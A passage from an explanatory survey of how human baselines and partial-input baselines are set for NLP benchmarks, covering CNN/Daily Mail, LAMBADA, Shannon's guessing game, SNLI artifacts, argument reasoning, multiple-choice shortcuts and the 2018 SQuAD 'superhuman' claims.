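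A sample of 100 is too small to estimate the ceiling precisely. With 25 bad questions out of 100, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 18% to 34%, which puts the ceiling before lucky guesses between 66% and 82%. Chen and colleagues also sorted the questions themselves and reported no agreement figure from independent judges. They had just built a system that scored 74% on these questions, so a ceiling near 75% suited them. They counted the questions they thought people could answer rather than those people got right, so the test still had no human baseline. The finding about single sentences is more secure, because even if all 25 bad questions had needed several sentences, only 27 of the 100 would have.

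Later scores are consistent with a low ceiling. *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016) lists five rival systems that scored between 73.3% and 74.7% on CNN, and an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, at 77.4%. *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* (2016) cites the hand check and suggests that its ensemble might be very near the maximum. The clustering is only supporting evidence, since these systems had similar designs and may have shared a weakness.

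### LAMBADA: passages that people could complete

Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, designed the test so that people could answer it correctly. Each item is a passage of about 75 words from an unpublished novel, with the last word missing. In one passage, musicians strike up a jig and people fill a courtyard, dancing in circles. The last sentence is "Aside from writing, I've always loved ____", and the answer is "dancing". Someone who saw only that sentence could think of hundreds of endings.

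Paperno and colleagues kept a passage only if it met four conditions:

1. Four language models (programs that assign a probability to each possible next word) all gave the right word a probability below 0.00175, or about 1 in 570.
2. A crowdworker guessed the word after reading the whole passage.
3. A second crowdworker did the same.
4. Ten more people, who saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each, all failed.

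About one in 25 of the passages shown to people were kept, leaving 10,022 items. Each had already been solved by two people, so there was little doubt that the task was feasible.

Paperno and colleagues tested five language models on LAMBADA. The three neural models scored 0%, and the other two, which predict each word from counts of short word sequences, scored 0.1%. Picking a capitalised word from the passage at random scored 7.3%, because nearly half the answers are names. The best model guessed the last word of 21.9% of unfiltered passages from the same novels, so the low scores were not due to broken models. Paperno and colleagues wrote that they would be surprised if minor modifications brought these models to human level.

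### The rise from 7.3% to 49%

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension*, noticed that in 83% of LAMBADA items the missing word also appears earlier in the passage. A system could therefore choose its answer from the words in the passage, as in CNN/Daily Mail. They collected 1.8 million training passages in which the last word had already appeared, and used them to train several of the readers that other teams had built for the news questions. Chen and colleagues' reader scored 21.7%, or 32.1% after a modification. The best system, the later Gated-Attention Reader with a few added features such as word frequency, scored 49.0%, even though it could not correctly answer the 17% of items whose missing word was not in the passage.

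Much simpler systems also beat every result in the original paper. Always choosing the passage's most frequent word, leaving out function words such as "the", scored 11.7%. A language model based on word counts scored 10.7% when Chu and colleagues restricted it to the same candidates, while a similar model had scored 0.1% without the restriction. The restriction helped only by ruling out tens of thousands of wrong answers.

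Chu and colleagues also had one native speaker attempt 100 items, and that person got 86 right. The dataset includes only items that two people had already solved, but some of those correct guesses were probably lucky, which helps explain why this reader missed some. The 86% is a rough figure because it comes from a single reader and has a 95% interval of about 78% to 91%.

The first scores were close to zero largely because Paperno and colleagues removed the passages that were easy for simple language models, then tested other language models on the rest. They acknowledged that standard models were "bound to fail on it by design" and called their experiments very preliminary. The models were also trained on ordinary novels, where the last word of a passage usually has not appeared shortly before. It appeared earlier in only about 14% of the unfiltered passages, compared with more than 80%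 of those in LAMBADA. Paperno and colleagues avoided training on LAMBADA-like passages because they wanted to test general-purpose models. That was reasonable, but it made the 0% almost no guide to how well a system designed for the task could do.

The 49% was not evidence of deep reading either. On the 100 hand-checked items, the best reader model was right 84% of the time when it only had to track who was speaking, but 21% of the time when the item needed outside knowledge. The human reader got 88% of the outside-knowledge items right. On the unfiltered passages, the model scored 9.3%, less than half the score of an ordinary language model.

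### Where LAMBADA scores stand now

General language models closed the rest of the gap. *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019) reports a score of 63.24% for GPT-2, the best result at the time, and a larger model raised the record to 68.0% in 2020. Progress seemed to be slowing, since doubling model size had recently added only 1.5 points, and some researchers argued that building ever larger models was not the way forward. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) then reported a score of 76.2% for GPT-3.

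GPT-3 did better still, at 86.4%, when its developers first showed it a few solved fill-in-the-blank examples. Without examples, nothing tells a language model that the next word must end the sentence, so it gives some probability to words that would continue it. The crowdworkers knew they were looking for a final word, and the examples gave the model the same information. The model in *PaLM*, which is larger than GPT-3, reached 89.7%, also with examples.

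Both of these scores fall inside the interval around Chu and colleagues' 86%, so machines have matched the human estimate, but one person's answers to 100 items can't show whether they have passed it. The scores are also hard to compare across papers. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports that switching from the official LAMBADA to the variant used for GPT-3 raised its own model's score from 27.8% to 40.5%. It also notes that, by the GPT-3 team's estimate, 57% of the test passages were in GPT-3's training data. The GPT-3 team found that this overlap had a negligible effect on the score, but the 2021 paper suggests that it may explain part of GPT-3's lead over the paper's own model.

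Researchers still use LAMBADA to compare small experimental models, which score far lower. For example, in *TopK Language Models* (2025), a new design scored 33.32% and the standard one 31.61%. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) reports more than 80% for a small model, but under an easier rule. Language models split long words into pieces, and this model had to supply only the last piece, with any earlier pieces given. Its developers state that the result can't establish accuracy on whole words.

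### Ordinary next-word prediction

On unfiltered passages, Chu and colleagues' human reader correctly guessed 36 of 100 final words, still well ahead of the best language model's 21.9%, though models later caught up.

People were tested on predicting text long before neural language models existed. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had a person guess a text one letter at a time, counting the space as a 27th letter, and revealed the right letter after each mistake. On one passage, the person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. In another version, the person kept guessing until the letter was right, and needed only one guess for 79 of 102 letters.

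Shannon wanted to measure English, not the person. The quantity he was after is the entropy, which is how uncertain the next letter remains, on average, to someone who makes the best possible use of the text so far. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. His idea was that the list of guess counts (1, 1, 3, 1 and so on) contains the same information as the text itself, because an exact twin of the guesser could use it to rebuild the text. If q₁ is the share of letters found on the first guess, q₂ the share found on the second, and so on, then

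Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

If a person guesses 80% of the letters correctly on the first try, 10% on the second and 10% on the third, the entropy is between 0.48 and 0.92 bits per letter. Shannon's actual data, with 100 preceding letters known, gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits.

The upper limit holds however badly the person guesses, because poor guesses only make the text look less predictable than it is. The lower limit assumes perfect guessing. Shannon knew that people don't guess perfectly, but he used rough calculations to argue that the limit still held.

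Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the measurement with four language models in place of the person. With 100 characters of context, the results fell within Shannon's range. But the uncertainty kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, longer than in any experiment with people, so English was more predictable than the human guesses had shown.

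A widely cited comparison from 2020 put people well ahead of machines at predicting words. It reported a perplexity of 12 for people and 20.5 for GPT-3. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits of uncertainty per word, so a perplexity of 12 is equivalent to choosing among 12 equally likely words. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues traced the 12 to its source in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) and found that nobody had measured it. Earlier researchers had asked people to rate how human various sentences looked, fitted a curve to the ratings of small models' output, and extended the curve far beyond the data. The two perplexities also came from different collections of text.

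Shlegeris and colleagues had sixty people read random web pages and guess the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. They were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same material, and GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller, beat every participant. Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

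Language models learn to estimate how probable each possible next word is, which is not quite the same task as picking the likeliest one. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes this objection to treating Shannon's game as language modelling, since the player has to name the right letter. Shlegeris and colleagues tried to address this with a second experiment, in which people saw two possible next tokens, the real one and one generated by GPT-2 small, and stated how likely each was to be the real one. People's perplexity, estimated from 1,640 such judgments, was again worse than GPT-2 small's.

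The second result is weaker than the first. It is based on only 120 pieces of text, players could choose from just 11 probabilities, and some found the scoring hard to understand. People are also poor at putting numbers on their confidence, which would raise their perplexity even if they had a good sense of what came next. The first experiment also put people at a disadvantage, because they don't normally think in pieces of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens, the gap narrowed considerably, though they couldn't tell how much of that was due to this disadvantage.

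People wrote much better than the models but lost to them at prediction, which requires weighing all the continuations another writer might have chosen rather than finding one good one. Knowing an enormous number of facts and names also helps with prediction. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises this as a possible confounder, and adds that models could beat people at prediction and still be bad at planning.

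High human scores therefore show that a task can be done, as on LAMBADA, but low scores like the ones here do not show that it can't. The students who could not spot fake hotel reviews did not show that their task was impossible either, but they had no training, whereas these players had been reading English all their lives. Anyone who took the players' 29% as the ceiling would have considered the task finished with GPT-Neo-125M, although GPT-3 could still do far better.

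Shannon's upper limit suggests a better rule. The ceiling is at least as high as the best score any human or machine has achieved on unseen text, because that score shows the text is at least that predictable. For next-word prediction, nobody knows how much higher the ceiling is.

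## Systems that answer without seeing the whole question

Hermann and colleagues replaced the names in CNN/Daily Mail with numbered markers so that a system would have to read the article. Many other benchmark makers assumed that answering their questions required reading the text. A partial-input baseline tests this assumption by giving a system only part of each item.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps:

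1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training item and test item down to that part.
3. Train a new system from scratch on the shortened training items.
4. Score it on the shortened test items.

Retraining on fragments matters because it lets the system learn any clues they contain about the answer. Without it, a system trained on whole items might do badly only because it has never seen fragments.

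If the retrained system clearly beats the trivial baseline, the part it was given contains information about the gold label. People seldom find such information by checking items one at a time. Suppose in a yes-or-no test, 80% of the questions containing "ever" have the answer "no". Each of those questions may be sound, and the pattern appears only when someone counts across the whole dataset, as a trained system in effect does.

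### Reading tests with the passage or the question scrambled

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) built partial-input baselines for five reading benchmarks. They scrambled the hidden part instead of deleting it, so that existing systems could run unchanged. To hide the question, they paired each passage with a random question but kept the original answer. To hide the passage, they randomized it, and if the system had to pick its answer from the passage, they scattered the possible answers among random words.

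One of the benchmarks was bAbI, a set of 20 tasks made of short computer-generated stories with a vocabulary of about 150 words. Passage-only systems scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks. On tasks 13 and 20 they scored 94% and 100%, the same as the system scored with the real questions. On task 18 the system scored 91% with the question alone and 93% with both the question and the passage.

Fifty percent is a rough standard, however, because Kaushik and Lipton did not report trivial baselines for these tasks. Task 18 counts among the 14, but it has only yes-or-no answers, so its passage-only score of 53% is close to guessing. On task 3, the passage-only system scored 60% and the full system only 39%. Seeing the real questions is unlikely to lower a system's score, so the full system was probably a poor one for that task.

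The Children's Book Test gives a system 20 sentences from a children's story, and the question is the 21st sentence with a word missing. The system chooses from ten candidate words, so guessing scores 10%. The table shows some of the test's results alongside those for three other benchmarks. The memory network and the gated-attention reader are both neural systems, and the latter was close to the best available on several fill-in-the-blank tests.

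| Test | System | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book, prepositions | Memory network | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| Children's Book, verbs | Memory network | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book, names | Memory network | 35.0 | 29.1 | 24.1 |
| Children's Book, names | Gated-attention reader | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What | Gated-attention reader | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
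| CNN | Gated-attention reader | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD (F1) | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

For verbs and prepositions, the memory network did slightly better without the story. A reader can often fill in a missing preposition from its own sentence, so these items are a weak test of whether a system can follow 20 sentences of a story. For names, the story added only 5.9 points to the memory network's score but 24.3 to the gated-attention reader's. Anyone who had tested only the memory network would have concluded that the story hardly mattered, so the full-input system needs to be a strong one too. Although the story helped both systems with names, question-only systems still beat 16 of the 19 results on names that the benchmark's makers had published.

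CNN held up much better. Its passage-only score of 38.3% is not far above the 33.2% that Hermann and colleagues got by always choosing the article's most frequent name. On Who-did-What, a similar test built from news articles that leaves the names in place, the passage alone gave 52.2% with an average of 3.5 candidates per question. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that systems had memorized facts about particular people. If so, CNN's numbered markers worked as intended. They judged CNN the most carefully designed of the fill-in-the-blank tests they examined. However, Chen and colleagues had found a quarter of a sample of CNN questions unanswerable, a flaw that a partial-input baseline cannot detect because it only reveals questions that are too easy.

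SQuAD looks better still. Systems given only the question or only the passage had low F1 scores, even though F1 gives partial credit for answers that share words with the gold label. The question-only score is low partly because the system had to pick its answer out of gibberish that also contained the answers to other questions.

A dataset can pass the test of hiding the whole question and still contain questions that systems can answer from the first few words. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, gave systems the passage and only the first few words of the question. On SQuAD, the F1 score was 14.9 with one word, 25.0 with two and 44.6 with four, compared with 77.2 with the full question. If a question starts with "when" and the passage contains a single date, the rest of the question is unnecessary. On MCTest, a set of multiple-choice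 questions about stories, accuracy was about the same with the first word as with the whole question (34.9% and 34.3%). Guessing scores 25% on MCTest and another team's system had reached 43.2%, so this result may again reflect a weak system more than an easy test.

### Judging an inference from one sentence

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they are related. If the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, the label is "entailment". If it makes the hypothesis definitely false, the label is "contradiction", and anything in between is "neutral". Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an example whose premise describes a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. In outline, its three hypotheses are:

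- Entailment: the dock has at least three people on it.
- Neutral: the woman sells the sticks to support her family.
- Contradiction: the woman is not accepting money for the sticks.

The example comes from SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 such pairs. Crowdworkers were shown a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. The labels are about equally common, so always choosing the most common one scores 34.3%. The task should be impossible without the premise, because a sentence about a woman supporting her family does not determine how it relates to an unseen caption.

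Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier, based on single words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone, and it scored 67.0%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently reached 69.0% with a neural network. The problem was smaller but still substantial in MultiNLI, a successor that draws its premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources. The simple classifier scored 53.9% on one of MultiNLI's two test sets, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label.

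The crowdworkers' habits explain much of this. An easy way to contradict a caption is to say that nobody is there or that the people in it are asleep. In the hypotheses Poliak and colleagues counted, all 52 uses of "Nobody" and 88% of the 108 uses of "sleeping" were labeled "contradiction". So were 84% of the uses of "cat", probably because many of the photos showed dogs. Workers wrote neutral sentences by adding a reason or a detail, so "because" and "tall" were associated with the "neutral" label. They wrote entailed sentences by making the caption vaguer, for example by changing "guitar" to "instrument". Length was also a clue, since neutral hypotheses tended to be long and entailed ones short.

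The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. SNLI's guidelines offered a sample caption about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence. "Animal" and "outdoors" later turned up among the words most typical of entailment.

Poliak and colleagues tried the same baseline on ten inference datasets, and on six it beat always guessing the most common answer, for different reasons. One dataset had been made by automatically swapping words for supposed paraphrases, which sometimes produced nonsense such as "That is the way the system creations", so bad grammar suggested the answer "not entailed". In another, the hypotheses included statements such as "Experts were sentient", which anyone can judge true without a premise. The baseline scored 86.6% on that dataset, above the best published result of 80.6%. Such items don't test inference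 from the premise, although using background knowledge to answer them isn't exactly cheating.

The best system that Gururangan and colleagues retrained scored 86.5% on SNLI, 52.2 points above always giving the most common answer. The hypothesis alone accounts for up to 32.7 of those points, or 63%. The same system scored 93.4% on the test items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest, and they concluded that such systems rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The drop fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because items without obvious cues may also be harder to reason about.

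### A near-human score on arguments

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task shows how a partial-input baseline can overturn a comparison with people. Each item has a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim. The system has to choose the warrant that makes the argument work. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right warrant is "Other search engines do not redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

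Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, built the benchmark and tested people on it. They drew 100 questions from the test set and gave ten to each of 173 people recruited online, who averaged 79.8%. Those with extensive formal training in reasoning or argumentation averaged 90.9%. In a competition on the benchmark the next year, all but one system scored 60% or lower, compared with 50% for guessing.

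Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, then tested BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before. Its best run scored 77.0%, within three points of the human average of 79.8%. This compares the best of 20 runs with an average person, and BERT's median score was 71.2%. Niven and Kao describe 79.8% as the score of untrained people, but it is the average for all 173 participants. Those without training probably scored a little lower, so BERT's best run may have been even closer to their score.

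Niven and Kao doubted that BERT knew enough about monopolies and search engines to choose the right warrant by reasoning. They trained it on the warrants alone, without the claims or reasons, and its best run still reached 71.2% accuracy. One cue was the word "not". Across the whole dataset, when only one of the two warrants contains "not", that warrant is correct 61% of the time. This is probably partly because crowdworkers wrote the wrong warrant first and then changed it as little as possible to make the right one. In the test set the figure was only 52%, so BERT must have been using other cues as well.

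To remove the cues, Niven and Kao added a reversed copy of every item. The claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the reason stays the same, and the previously wrong warrant becomes the right one. A system given only the warrants gets the same pair both times, so it makes the same choice and is right exactly once, which gives it a score of 50% whatever words the warrants contain. BERT was also given the claims and reasons, so it could have scored higher, but its best run scored 53.3% and its median was 50.5%.

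BERT's score was close to people's but meant little, because of the problem Schlangen described, in which people need a capability only because they can't pick up the patterns that a machine can. BERT had learned from 1,210 labelled training items, and the people in the survey had seen none of them. The gap formula doesn't reveal this problem. Measured from guessing, BERT's best run closed 91% of the gap to the human average, (77.0 − 50) / (79.8 − 50). Measured from the warrants-only score, it closed 67%, which still looks high for a system that later performed at about chance.

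Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is fair for this model trained on these items, but it doesn't show that BERT couldn't have learned the task from better ones. They reported no human score on the reversed items. Some negated claims may be awkward to read, but people would be very unlikely to fall to 50%.

### What low and high partial scores leave open

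BERT's best score was nearly six points higher when it also saw the claim and the reason, and the balanced test suggests that those points came from cues too. Some patterns appear only when several parts of the input are seen together, so a partial-input baseline misses them.

Feng and colleagues built an extreme case. They added a code letter to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the two letters together gave away the label:

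| Letter in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each letter occurs once with every label, so the code doesn't help a system that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis. A system that sees both can score 100% without understanding any of the text.

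They found a milder version in SNLI itself. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% on the hypothesis alone. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, correctly answering 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. One of these paired the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" with the noun "camera". People in photo captions tend to smile at cameras, so "camera" and "crying" together suggest a contradiction. A low partial-input score therefore shows only that this particular system could not find useful cues in this particular part of the input.

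A high score can mislead in the opposite direction. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) compare models to students. A student who sees only half of every exercise has to learn the tricks, but one who sees whole exercises may still learn to do them properly.

To find out which had happened, they took SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got right, and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. In one item, the premise described a little girl walking an ox in a field, and the hypothesis said she was riding her ox in a desert. The new premise put her on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment. The hypothesis and its cues stayed the same, so a system that relied on the hypothesis alone would repeat its old answer and usually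 be wrong.

RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on ordinary SNLI items with both sentences, averaged about 73% on 300 of these rewritten items and did about as well on 300 from a related task, so it was clearly using the premises. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but in their own results it scored only 42% where the label changed from neutral to entailment. RoBERTa had scored 91% on ordinary SNLI items, so the cues probably still caused some errors on the rewritten ones. The rewritten items may also have been less clear-cut. A second person who labelled them without seeing the answers had a kappa of 0.78 with the first, or agreement on roughly 85% of them.

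Both experiments changed the right answer while leaving the cue in place. BERT fell to chance on the argument task, while RoBERTa kept most of its accuracy on SNLI. Training set size may explain part of the difference, since SNLI has several hundred times as many training items. The partial-input scores were about 70% in both cases, so they could not have been used to predict the difference.

Researchers still rely on this distinction. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines AI judges that look for the error in the record of an AI agent's failed attempt at a task. It tests whether a judge is following a cue by moving the cue elsewhere in the record and leaving the error in place. If the judge's answer changes, the change must be due to the cue.

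### Answering from the options alone

Many tests for current language models are multiple-choice, and the obvious partial-input baseline for them shows only the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option this way. The last column below shows how much of the gap between chance accuracy and 100% it closed.

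| Test | Guessing | Options only | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag (how a description continues) | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (a cleaned-up HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 91% |

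Two attempts at improvement seem to have backfired. MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten, and a language model wrote many of the new wrong answers. This made guessing much harder, but machine-written options apparently differ from the right ones in ways that a classifier can learn. GoldenSwag selected HellaSwag items on which models did worse when simply asked to choose without the question, but a model trained to choose that way did better on those items than on the original set.

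Without seeing the questions, Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro after training on the answer options, but 23% when Chandak and colleagues just asked it to choose. The higher score shows how much the options alone reveal about the answers. It doesn't measure how much of an ordinary model's score comes from such shortcuts, and Chandak and colleagues note that a model may not use them when it can see the question.

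Large models do well even without such training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options from 1,000 questions in each of three tests. All 12 models beat guessing, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, most of which have four options.

The models' written reasoning also suggests that such scores need not come from superficial cues. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum, one model guessed that the missing question asked for a renewable resource and picked trees. On ARC, when models guessed a question before choosing an option, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time if they chose correctly and 9% of the time if they chose wrongly. Other answers relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Balepur and colleagues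 argue that working out the missing question takes knowledge and skill, so success without the question does not always mean the test is flawed.

That argument has some weak points. These public questions may have been in the models' training data, in which case a good "guess" would be partly recall. Written reasoning also does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, although these explanations passed several consistency checks. The study also lacks a human baseline, which would help because people who know the subject but have never seen the test could show how well sensible guessing can score.

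*BenchMarker* (2026), by Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, turns the distinction into an automatic check. Three models see only the answer options, vote on the answer and guess the question. The check flags an item only if the vote is right and the guessed question is wrong, which suggests that the models reached the answer without working out the question. It flagged 21% of the items in SocialIQA, a test about everyday social situations (the paper's text has "ScholarIQA", apparently a slip). The 21% is a rough estimate, because the best AI judge of whether two questions matched agreed with human annotators on 82% of a validation sample.

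Better options can remove some shortcuts. In one ARC item about a reaction that gives off heat, a model picked "car engine" because the other three options were things found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", the model no longer found the answer without the question. Chandak and colleagues prefer to drop the options. The tested model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as the reference answer. On difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program could verify, the second model's verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the program's, at 0.97 after correction for chance. With a multiple-choice version of the same problems, agreement was only 0.26, mostly because the tested model got credit for problems it could not solve without the options.

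## SQuAD: a human score taken from agreement between annotators

In SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, the reader answers each question by highlighting a phrase in a Wikipedia passage, so there are no answer options that could give the answer away. SQuAD was also hard to answer without both the question and the passage, since systems scored very low when Kaushik and Lipton hid either one. Its weak point was the human score, which measured how often crowdworkers highlighted the same words. In January 2018 two companies' systems passed that score by a fraction of a point, and news outlets reported that computers could read better than people.

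### The task and its first baselines

For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) drew 536 articles from the 10,000 most prominent on English Wikipedia. They paid crowdworkers $9 an hour to write up to five questions about each paragraph and highlight the answers, which produced 107,785 questions. In one passage, precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

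SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to a gold label, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit. If p is the share of the words in the given answer that also appear in the gold label, and r is the share of the gold label's words that appear in the given answer, then

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

Suppose the gold label is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a reader highlights "monsoon trough". Scoring ignores "the", so the gold label has four words. Both of the reader's words are among them, so precision is 1, and they make up half of the label, so recall is 0.5. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 67%. Exact match is 0, although the reader found the right place. When a question has several gold labels, the answer gets its highest score against any of them.

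| Method | Exact match (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Sliding window | 12.5 | 19.7 |
| Sliding window with word distance | 13.0 | 20.0 |
| Logistic regression | 40.4 | 51.0 |
| People | 77.0 | 86.8 |

The sliding-window method finds the sentence that shares the most words with the question, then picks a phrase from it, also by matching words. Logistic regression, a statistical classifier, used 180 million features, including which words the question and the sentence share and how those words connect grammatically to the candidate answer. The classifier found the right sentence 79.3% of the time, so most of its errors came from choosing the wrong phrase within that sentence. It could choose only phrases that a parser had marked as grammatical units, which ruled out 22.7% of the right answers on the development questions.

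Even with that handicap, the logistic regression classifier gave later researchers a much more realistic baseline than the sliding window. A neural system reached an F1 of 70.3% within months, 50 points above the sliding window but only 19 above the classifier.

### Where the human score came from

To make the scoring fairer and gauge human performance, Rajpurkar and colleagues had at least two more crowdworkers answer every development and test question. They suggested a pace of five questions in two minutes and again paid $9 an hour. They treated the second answer to each question as the human prediction and used the other answers as gold labels.

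The human score is therefore in effect an agreement rate, and people can disagree without anyone being wrong. Rajpurkar and colleagues report that most mismatches came from including or leaving out inessential words, as with the monsoon trough. Their scores by type of answer support this. On the development questions, people's F1 was 95.4% when the answer was a person's name, which leaves little doubt about what to highlight, and 82.4% when it was a verb phrase. A few mismatches were more serious. *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, describes a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament. One person highlighted "Edinburgh" and two others highlighted "Scottish Parliament building". The first answer is sensible, but it scores zero on both measures because it shares no words with the other two.

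The annotators also had fewer gold answers to match than the systems did. If a question has three answers, a system can match any of them, but the person who gave the second answer can match only the first or the third.

To see how much this can matter, suppose that everyone finds the right place in the passage on every question. Each time, 70% of people highlight a short phrase and 30% a longer one, independently of each other. A person then matches at least one of two others with probability

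0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) = 79%

| Who answers | Against two people | Against three people |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who picks the short phrase 70% of the time | 79% | 88% |
| Someone who always picks the short phrase | 91% | 97% |

A system that behaved exactly like a person would score 88%, nine points more than the person, because its answers are compared with one extra gold label. A system that had learned which phrase crowdworkers usually choose would score 97%. Systems can learn such habits from SQuAD's more than 87,000 training questions, while the crowdworkers had only their instructions. Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues also conclude that scoring one arbitrary annotator against two others probably underestimated human performance.

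The human score was also unstable. In the first version of SQuAD, people's F1 was 90.5% on the development questions and 86.8% on the test questions, even though Rajpurkar and colleagues had divided the articles at random and their classifier scored 51.0% on both sets. On the revised version, SQuAD 1.1, Stanford's leaderboard gives people 82.3% for exact match and 91.2% for F1, which are 5.3 and 4.4 points higher than the original test scores. The neural system with an F1 of 70.3%, however, scored about the same on both versions.

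### January 2018

On 11 January 2018, Alibaba's system scored 82.44% for exact match, compared with 82.304% for people. The company's announcement on Alizila, *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, quotes Luo Si, Alibaba's chief language scientist, on "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Microsoft's system scored 82.65%, but the company was slightly more cautious, announcing an AI that answered questions about a document "as well as a human".

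The press was less careful. Fortune ran a Bloomberg story, *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), on 15 January, and CNN reported the next day that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

The test has 9,533 questions, so Alibaba led by 13 questions and Microsoft by 33. The human score has a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 points, or about 73 questions, and allowing for questions that share a passage would widen it. Both companies led only on exact match, the measure on which differences in wording lower human scores most. According to the AI Index (2021), a yearly statistical report on the field, no system passed the human F1 score until September 2018.

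On the leaderboard in March 2018, a system called QANet scored 82.7% for exact match, slightly above people, but 89.0% for F1, about two points below them. An exact match always has an F1 of 100%, so we can calculate the average F1 on the remaining questions. It was (91.2 − 82.3) / (100 − 82.3), or about 50%, for people and about 37% for QANet, so when people missed the exact phrase, their answers tended to be closer to it than QANet's were.

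Researchers objected on several grounds. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, told reporters that the human evaluation was meant to check the quality of the dataset, not to measure people's abilities. According to Full Fact, one of SQuAD's creators said that "even elementary school reading comprehensions are harder". In Valley News, Stephen Merity of the software company Salesforce called the result an amazing achievement but said it was "madness" to describe it as superhuman. He pointed out that these systems could not signal when a passage lacked the answer. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that small changes to a paragraph could make the systems fail badly.

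Another objection came from Michael Littman of Brown University, who told the Associated Press (2018), in *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines*, that a system could not do better than people on such a test, "because people are defining what's correct". Taken literally, this is too strong, because a system can outscore the average annotator by giving the usual answer more reliably than any one person does. But Littman is right that the extra points are little evidence of reading ability, since the system could earn all of them by highlighting the phrase that most people would have highlighted.

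Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that computers were still a long way from reading general text as people do. The same report describes one of the system's mistakes. When asked which Carolina Panthers player made the most interceptions in 2015, it named Josh Norman, who had four, although the passage also listed Kurt Coleman with seven.

### What practised readers score

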